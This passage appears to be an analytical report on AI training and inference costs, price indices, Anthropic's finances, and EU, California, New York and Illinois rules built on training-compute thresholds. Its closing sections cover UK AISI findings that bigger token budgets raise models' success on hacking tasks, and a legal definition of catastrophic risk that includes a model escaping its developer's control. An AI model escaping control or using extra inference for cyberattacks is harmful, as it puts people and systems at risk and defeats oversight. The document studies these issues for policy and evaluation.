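### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

R1's success in January 2025 drew attention to how little its base model, DeepSeek-V3, appeared to have cost. The published figure of $5.576 million covered only the final training run, and 96% of it was for pretraining. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and pretrained on a trillion tokens every 3.7 days.

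The figure leaves out the earlier research and test runs, staff costs, and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1. It also counts the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour, so it doesn't show how much a company must spend on hardware before it can start.

Even so, the number was hard to reconcile with the belief that only the best-funded companies could build frontier models. Cottier and colleagues had estimated the cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million, or roughly twice that at cloud prices. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on the faster H100, eleven times as many as V3, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes Llama's performance as comparable to V3's or worse. V3's training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

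The 6ND rule explains most of the difference from Llama. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, an elevenfold gap, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* also checked whether DeepSeek's claim was plausible. The paper's formulas predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek had cut the cost of reaching a given quality with a mixture of experts, lower-precision arithmetic and a smaller KV cache, but each operation still took about as much chip time as usual.

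DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem had never been money, but the bans on shipping advanced chips to China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats V3 as evidence that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from building near-frontier models. That seems right, but V3 came from an experienced team that already had thousands of chips, so it is much weaker evidence that a team without that experience or those chips could train a similar model for a few million dollars.

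OpenAI also seems to have trained a better model with less compute in 2025. It has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5, released that February, or of GPT-5, released in August, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, probably used less. Epoch AI's explanation was that extra compute had become more useful in post-training than in pretraining. Post-training had used so little compute before that OpenAI could expand it greatly on a smaller base model and still use less in total than GPT-4.5 had. Doing the same with a larger base model would have taken longer, and competitors were releasing their own reasoning models. Epoch AI did not expect later generations to keep using less compute.

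### Four costs with different trends

People arguing about whether AI is getting cheaper often confuse four quantities. The price per token is what a provider charges for each unit of text. The price per completed task also depends on how many tokens a model uses and how often it succeeds. The cost of running the best available model can rise even while matching any earlier level of ability gets cheaper. A company's total compute bill grows as it adds customers and does more research, whatever happens to prices.

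The table shows how fast each has changed. The token price estimates come from Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* and Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). The figures for the cost of completing a test come from *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). Anthropic's compute bill comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

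| Quantity | Period | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token of the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | down 7% |
| Price per token for the same ability, averaged over models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | down about 40% |
| Price per token of the cheapest model with a given test score | April 2023 to March 2025 | down 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Cost of completing a test with a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | down about 5-fold to 10-fold |
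| Cost of completing a test with the best model available | April 2024 to November 2025 | up 3-fold to 18-fold |
| Anthropic's total compute bill | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | up 3.8-fold |

### Why estimates of token prices differ so much

Suppose one company sells a model for $10 per million tokens all year, and in July a rival releases a much better model at the same price. An index that tracks individual models shows no change, because neither model's price has changed. But $10 now buys more ability than it did in June, so the price of a given amount of ability has fallen.

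Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured the second kind of change by combining 21,024 posted prices with an estimate of each model's ability. That estimate came from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The calculation fits the formula

log(price) = constant + β × ability + month effect

where β is how much more customers pay for a more capable model. The month effect then shows how prices have changed for models of equal ability. The average posted price rose by about 7% a year, so the entire fall came from better models arriving at similar prices. Half of it occurred in just two months of 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data in February, and two small versions of GPT-5 did so in September. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall at all, though the estimate is loose enough to allow a modest fall or rise.

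The 40% is uncertain. Zhu used three methods to allow for errors in the ability estimates, and they gave falls of between 40% and 59% a year. The scale relies on ten older benchmarks to link early models with recent ones, and six of these showed signs that newer models had seen the questions during training. Leaving out the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them. All three methods then gave a fall of about 30% a year, and two of the three margins of error included zero.

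Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given test score, and the rate of decline depended heavily on which score it chose. This measure suits a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu's index gives every listed model the same weight, including models that few people use. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that prices for the same ability fell about sevenfold a year with equal weights, and about 21-fold when heavily used models counted for more. All 56 came from one marketplace, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement between Epoch AI's and Zhu's estimates comes from which models they count.

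### Why a cheaper token may not mean a cheaper task

An AI agent processes far more text than it generates. In the coding tasks in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), output made up about 3% of the tokens but at least half of the cost at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Input that the provider had already processed and stored made up 90% or more of the tokens but only 27 to 38% of the cost. Halving the price of output would cut the total cost by about a quarter, and halving the price of stored input would cut it by 13 to 19%.

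Failures also add to the cost. On one of the tasks, a bug in an astronomy program, the model succeeded in 47% of low-effort runs and 99% of high-effort runs when given only the original bug report. If a user can recognise failures and try again, each success takes about 2.1 low-effort runs on average, so low effort saves money only if a run costs less than about half as much as a high-effort run.

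Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, avoided part of this problem by working out what it cost to complete whole benchmarks. They took Epoch AI's records of the tokens each model had used and multiplied them by past prices, which they recovered from archived web pages. They then fitted

log(cost) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × years

The logit transformation, ln(score / (1 − score)), accounts for the 100% limit on scores. The coefficient β2 gives the yearly change in cost for the same score. For example, a value of −1.67 means the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

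The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On a mock version of the AIME mathematics exam, it fell 11.7-fold, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, the estimates were lower, at 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold.

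Zhu cites a later Epoch AI estimate, by Emberson and Roodman, that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. The estimate takes into account the choice of how long a model reasons. Zhu could not test it, because Zhu's own data covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman had found to be cheapest at some level, and the token counts all came from the summer of 2026. Zhu withdrew an earlier result on the price per task for that reason.

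### How much of the fall comes from better methods

Prices can fall because chips improve, competition reduces profits, or developers do more with the same computation. To isolate the last of these, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mock AIME. After dividing by the improvement in hardware, they attributed the remaining declines of about 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year to better algorithms.

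This estimate is rough, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9. When the calculation includes every open-weight model, the two figures drop to 0.85 and 1.9, so no gain remains on GPQA Diamond after allowing for hardware. Estimates also vary widely with the choice of test. Gundlach and colleagues cite other work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on a set of MATH problems and 3.2-fold a year on AIME.

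The estimate from the debate over thresholds was that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold increase a year. That estimate covers the cost of training, and some improvements lower the cost of either training or inference but not both. Reinforcement learning, for instance, can make a model more capable with little extra training while making each answer longer and more expensive.

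Longer answers help explain why the best models became more expensive to run even as older abilities became cheaper. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference prices fall tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. When they held the cost of running the test fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond rose only about half as fast. Adjusting for cost made much less difference in mathematics and software. It made no difference among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, but seven points are too few to separate the effect of time from the effect of spending.

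### Where a company's compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only a small part to final training runs. Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 separates the cost of serving paying customers from all other compute costs, but does not separate experiments from final runs. Tom's Hardware estimated the remaining items.

| Billions of dollars | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
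|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Compute for all purposes | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free use of Claude (estimate, at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Paying customers accounted for at most 44% of the compute bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. The last row includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, and reinforcement learning consists partly of generating answers, so a good deal of the $5.93 billion also paid for inference.

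Anthropic earned $1.14 in revenue per dollar of serving costs in the first period and $6.84 in the second. More efficient models and chips probably explain part of the increase, but Anthropic also reported that customers wanted more compute than it could supply. The shortage limited what Anthropic could spend on serving them.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 4.8 times as much as a year earlier, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). About $5 billion of capacity came from short-term contracts, which Anthropic said were significantly more expensive than its multi-year agreements. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that compute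 cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months, more than half of all operating expenses. Compute cost $7.3 billion in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal figure quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

The press published OpenAI's accounts for 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. These totals do not separate the cost of training from the cost of serving users.

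Lower prices can raise total spending if people use the models much more. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because it was more efficient and had a lower price. Customers would have to run about 67% more tasks to spend as much as before. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) discusses whether such cuts will bring a boom or a ruinous price war. It cites a calculation that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth slowed from 88% in February to 4% in September. Customers could also cut back quickly, since 83% of revenue in the first half of the year depended on usage.

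Anthropic is nevertheless planning for far more use. It has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and expects to incur half of that before December 2030.

### Distillation and open-weight models

A developer can benefit from another company's spending through distillation, which means training a weaker "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher" model. This is often much cheaper than reinforcement learning because the student can start from answers that already work. A model learning by trial and error uses much of its compute on attempts that fail.

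Training a student model on a teacher's answers can cost little. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, 100,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in total, would cost a developer $40,000. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on them would take 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule, or about 130 chip-hours, which cost less than $300 at the rates in the worked example. The student also needs pretraining, but its developer can start from an open-weight model that someone else paid to train. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

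Providers can limit distillation by hiding a model's reasoning and showing only its final answer, which gives the student model less to learn from. Benchmark scores also tend to overstate how well the student does other work. Anthropic has tried to restrict distillation, although the customers who do it also pay for the tokens. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that the amended filing gives no detail on how distillation affects revenue.

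Open-weight models spread abilities further, since their users don't have to train anything. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* put the gap between the best open-weight and closed models at four months. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of about a year. The lag may have shortened, but the two estimates may measure it differently. For many users the gap matters less than it looks. In November 2025 open-weight models gave the best results on GPQA Diamond at low and medium cost, while closed models were mostly ahead only at the highest scores.

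Publishing a model's parameters is also hard to reverse. A company can block a customer or add safeguards when it runs the model on its own machines, but it cannot control how other people use the model once they have copied the parameters.

### Who gains from greater efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguished two effects of cheaper training. Under the access effect, more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. Under the performance effect, everyone can train a better model for the same money, so the richest developers can build models with abilities that no earlier model had.

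If the rates from the threshold debate hold, better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard every nine months, and the operations a dollar buys double every 2.1 years. Together, these would cut the cost of training such a model 3.5-fold a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $8 million in two years and $2.3 million in three. A group with $1 million could afford it after about 3.7 years. By then, a developer that still had $100 million to spend could do the equivalent of a $10 billion run today, so it would still have a hundred times the group's compute.

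How much that lead protects people depends on the kind of harm. A criminal breaking into a small company's computers needs only a model that is good enough for the job, and a better model elsewhere doesn't make the criminal's model weaker. The better model helps if defenders use it first to find and fix the weaknesses the criminal would exploit. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore placed particular responsibility on the developers with the most compute, who are likely to discover a dangerous ability before it spreads.

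Events since 2023 fit both effects. DeepSeek trained a near-frontier model on a modest budget, while Anthropic multiplied its spending and kept releasing more capable models. But the calculation above assumes that the group trains its own model. If open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months, the group can get a comparable model in four months instead of 3.7 years, and defenders have that much less time to prepare.

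### Who can afford the strongest abilities

Even when a model's parameters are free to download, running the model takes chips, and getting the best results can take a great deal of inference. Gundlach and colleagues worried that if the best models kept getting more expensive to use, access would be concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets. This would limit casual misuse, since few people would spend thousands of dollars on one attempt. It would do less to stop a government or a well-funded criminal group, and it would leave ordinary companies and independent researchers with weaker tools.

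The main reply is that the high cost does not last long. If costs fall thirteenfold a year, the rate Emberson and Roodman give, a thousandfold difference would disappear in 2.7 years, a little sooner than at the rate Epoch AI gave in its reply to Ord. Gundlach and colleagues also found that costs fell fastest for the strongest models. The cost of a given result dropped 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. At those rates, after a year, a $3,000 result would cost about $100 in the highest range and about $1,800 in the lowest.

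This creates a problem for safety researchers, which Ben Cottier's talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes. Models do better the more a tester spends on running them, and the same performance soon becomes much cheaper. A tester with a small budget can therefore miss an ability that many people can afford a year or two later.

The forecasts of falling cost also depend on having enough chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and Anthropic expects to keep buying more short-term capacity in the near future, even though it is expensive. If the shortage lasts, the strongest abilities may stay expensive for longer than the rates of cost decline in 2024 and 2025 imply.

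## 2025 to mid-2026: new laws keep the training test

By the start of 2025, reasoning models had weakened the link between training compute and ability, but lawmakers kept using training compute to decide which models to cover. Over the next eighteen months, the European Commission explained how developers should count it, and California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models. The Commission's guidelines and the laws of California and New York all count the compute used for reinforcement learning. The two states also reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues.

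### How the EU counts training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final reading of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It generally takes the Act's basic category of general-purpose models to begin at 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The Commission preferred this measure because developers can estimate it fairly easily as a single number, though it called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The extra duties for models with systemic risk still begin at 10^25 FLOP.

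For the higher threshold, a developer adds up all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including everything that directly updates its parameters. The total includes reinforcement learning, whereas Heim and Koessler had wanted to count only pretraining. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is public. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, the compute for the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning should count.

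The total leaves out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and research that only adds to the staff's knowledge. It also leaves out compute that went into a teacher model used for distillation, or into a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. Counting the teacher's compute would have caused a different problem by pushing every small model distilled from a teacher above 10^25 FLOP over the threshold.

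Developers can estimate the total with the 6ND rule or from their hardware records:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak achieved

In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At half of peak speed, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the 41% of peak that the Olmo team measured, it would be 5.4 × 10^23, still within the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows.

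The developer makes this estimate before the main pretraining run. If the planned total is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If not, it must track its compute use while it continues developing the model.

### Modified models and exceptions

A company that further trains someone else's model may become the provider of the resulting model under the Act, and so legally responsible for it. The Commission looks at whether the new training used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. That much training would cost about $4.6 million on the worked example's assumptions. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too,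 and the company takes on the full set of duties.

The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. It expected few companies to reach a third at first. Less compute can still change a model a lot, as it did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Its reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining of its base model, according to Epoch AI, but made it far better at mathematics. The fraction is only an indication, and the underlying question is whether the change significantly affected the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

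A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission expects benchmark results or other evidence that the model does not match the most advanced ones. Before training is complete, the provider can use forecasts of those results. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way to manage a risk that still exists. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

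The standard for the most advanced models rises as models improve, but the threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. Each year, it should therefore become easier for a model slightly above the threshold to qualify as an exception. Forecasters expected about 165 models to be above the threshold by the end of 2028, so the Commission may have many of these cases to decide.

The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but it has to give new reasons.

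### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission could classify models from that date, but it had no way to enforce the rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model recalled. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

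The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with turnover above €500 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 3% of which is about $1 billion.

Providers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice, and the Commission then focuses on whether they do. A provider that doesn't follow the code has to explain its own methods and may face more requests for information and access to its models.

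### Three state laws

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly identical definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

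Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's House had passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised, so Illinois probably uses the same compute and revenue figures as the other two. The Illinois penalties and reporting deadline in the table come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

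| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Same as California | Probably the same |
| Revenue test for a "large" developer | More than $500 million in the previous year | Same as California | Probably the same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
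| Other main duties | Publish a report on each new model; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and report on risks from internal use | Same as California; large developers must also register and help pay for oversight | Similar to New York; large developers must also have an independent audit every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
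| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The laws of California and New York concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

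SB 53 mostly requires developers to say what they will do about such risks and then do it. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, would have banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a yearly audit. SB 53 dropped both provisions, but Illinois has now brought back the audit. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers there must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of their published documents. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety framework requirements, which is not the same as testing the model independently.

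The penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day, so a $3 million fine would equal less than an hour of revenue. The laws probably depend more on publicity than on fines. The California and Illinois laws also protect employees from retaliation for reporting problems.

### Why the states added a revenue test

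A fixed compute threshold covers more small companies as chips get cheaper. SB 1047 would have dealt with this by covering only training runs that also cost more than $100 million. But a developer would have had to calculate the cost of each run at average cloud prices. Annual revenue is easier to determine because it is already in the developer's accounts.

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The $500 million test includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small laboratory owned by a large corporation counts as a large developer. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have fewer duties. They must publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

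Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford safety staff and lawyers, but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a very capable model and still not count as large. The legislators wrote that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are some of the main reasons for using compute, so it may be hard to replace. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

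### The objection from inference

Adding up training compute treats every operation as equally useful. Epoch AI questioned this in a 2025 essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind, which has its own interest in the rules. The essay compared GPT-4o with o1 at its high setting. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH set, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thought o1's extra training had probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, in which case the total counted under the rules would have risen by less than 10% while the model became much more capable.

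That comparison is rough because OpenAI has not published the compute figures, o1 may not have been built on GPT-4o, and some of the gain came from o1's longer answers. The mismatch may also shrink as companies do more reinforcement learning, because the laws count that compute. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every three to five months. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord put Grok 4's post-training at about 10^26 FLOP, which alone is as much as the American threshold. He saw little sign that it had made the model much better.

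The total may also leave out compute that helped make the model capable. Epoch AI gave the example of phi-4, for which generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data if the data is not public. The definitions in California and New York mention fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. None of these rules counts the compute used to train a teacher model, although a model distilled from it gets much of its ability from the teacher. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

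Inference most directly undermines the assumption that a model's abilities are more or less settled when training ends. In an example from Ord, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs as well as one trained with 10^27. His rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference has the same effect as increasing pretraining three to ten times. Four such increases would then match 81 to 10,000 times more pretraining, and the factor of 1,000 in his example is within that range. But he says that gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten, so the example is close to the limit of what current methods can do.

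Ord expects the cost to limit such large amounts of inference to a few important tasks at first. That limit offers little protection if a single success would be dangerous. Stealing a model's parameters to run it as a business would be less attractive, because the thief would still have to pay for all that inference. But someone who wanted help with one biological weapon would have more models to choose from.

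Tools can also make a model more capable without extra training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which lets a model do far more than it could alone by giving it access to files, databases and other software.

Inference also makes it harder for governments to see what companies are doing. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, while inference can be spread over many data centres. Ord therefore expects governments to learn less by watching the largest sites. He also warns that a company could use inference to train better and better internal models. The EU would count that compute, but he points out that its oversight only applies once a model is on the EU market.

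The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap somewhat. They treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. SB 53 goes further. It requires large developers to assess the risks of using their frontier models internally and normally to send the state a summary every three months. Under either rule, the public might still not learn how capable those models are.

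### What the critics would change

Ord would keep compute thresholds but make sure that risk assessments account for inference. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to do this, so they should at least be testing the models that the EU selects by training compute with realistic amounts of inference.

Ord also considers a second, lower threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, for models whose post-training lets them make good use of long reasoning. This would cover more of the models that inference makes dangerous, but also many that few people worry about, such as Olmo 3 32B, an open research model that used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining. He accepts that such a rule would be more complicated and less clear-cut, which would weaken what makes thresholds useful.

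Regulators could also select models by testing what they can do with a large inference budget. Ord notes that the EU could do this under its existing law, since the Commission can designate models based on their capabilities. California would have to change SB 53 to do the same.

Epoch AI doubts that adjusting the threshold will be enough, because researchers do not know how much each kind of training compute contributes or how the different kinds interact. It recommends doing more research on better measures and combining compute with benchmarks and expert testing. It also suggests regulating particular uses of AI or the companies that develop it.

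### Regulating companies instead of models

Under a company-based rule, a developer has duties because of its size or activities, regardless of which model it is working on. Ord cites *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, and thinks the difficulty of seeing internal models may strengthen the case for this approach. A regulator could ask a company what its best systems can do, even if they are unreleased, and what it plans to build next.

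Such a rule would also avoid many arguments about what to count. A developer may train one model on another's answers, run thousands of experiments, and use an internal model to improve the next one. Dividing that compute among individual models is hard, but a company-wide rule wouldn't require it because the same company used all of it. Requirements for security, staff training and whistleblower protection also make more sense for a whole company than for one model at a time.

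The main drawback is that companies the rule doesn't cover can produce dangerous models. A revenue test would miss a well-funded start-up, and a research-spending test could miss a company that had found a cheaper way to train. Rules for the original developer also do little to control what other people do with a model once its parameters are public.

California and New York combine a training test with a revenue test. Each state's law applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started to, and a developer's revenue then determines most of its duties. A company with huge revenue that had never started training a model above the threshold would have no duties under either law, however much inference it used.

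### Compute as a cheap first filter

Neither Ord nor Epoch AI concludes that lawmakers should abandon compute thresholds. Ord argues that models trained with a lot of compute benefit from inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be among those with the largest training runs. Epoch AI thinks compute is still a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training and others can check it afterwards. It also thinks a threshold can be useful for choosing which models to examine, even without predicting exactly what they will be able to do.

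A threshold is also much cheaper to apply than the alternatives. A developer can estimate its training compute from records it already keeps, while a serious test of dangerous abilities needs experts. If regulators had to test every new model to decide which ones needed further testing, they would need far more staff and money.

This defence works better in the EU than in the American states, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature, which would then have to pass another law.

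## 2026: measured danger depends on the inference budget

If training compute only indicates which models regulators should examine, they need tests to determine which of those models are dangerous. Nearly every such test limits the tokens, time or money a model can use on each task. When the model reaches the limit, the tester records a failure, even if the model was one step from succeeding. A claim that a model "cannot" do something is therefore incomplete without the test's budget and setup.

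In cybersecurity tests, the token limit rarely mattered until late 2025, because most models soon got stuck and extra tokens helped them little. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests leading models before release, has since found that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. It reported this in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post written with the security company Irregular. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could move it across a danger threshold.

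A fixed token budget limits models most on the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model used to solve it, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. Token use scaled with human time to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI estimated that the best models could complete two-hour cyber tasks with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14-hour tasks with the same reliability when given 50 million. The longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

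AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit to track progress over the years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a constant limit keeps results comparable, and that without one the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. These are sensible reasons to keep the limit for measuring trends, but results obtained under it are a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

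### How scores rose with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), a study led from AISI, measured the effect in several fields. It tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts it learned whether each answer it submitted was correct, and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when the text grew too long, it summarised the earlier part and continued. An attempt also ended if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

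The study added earlier AISI results from two cyber tests, one run on ten models and the other on five. The table shows average gains across the six models, measured from the top of the usual budget range.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, points | Scores at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | Still rising for all six models |
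| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Older models level, newer ones mostly rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Level for most models |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Level within the usual budget |
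| Short hacking tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | – | Still rising for all ten models |
| Simulated network attack | 1, with 32 steps | – | 100 million | – | Still rising for three of five models |

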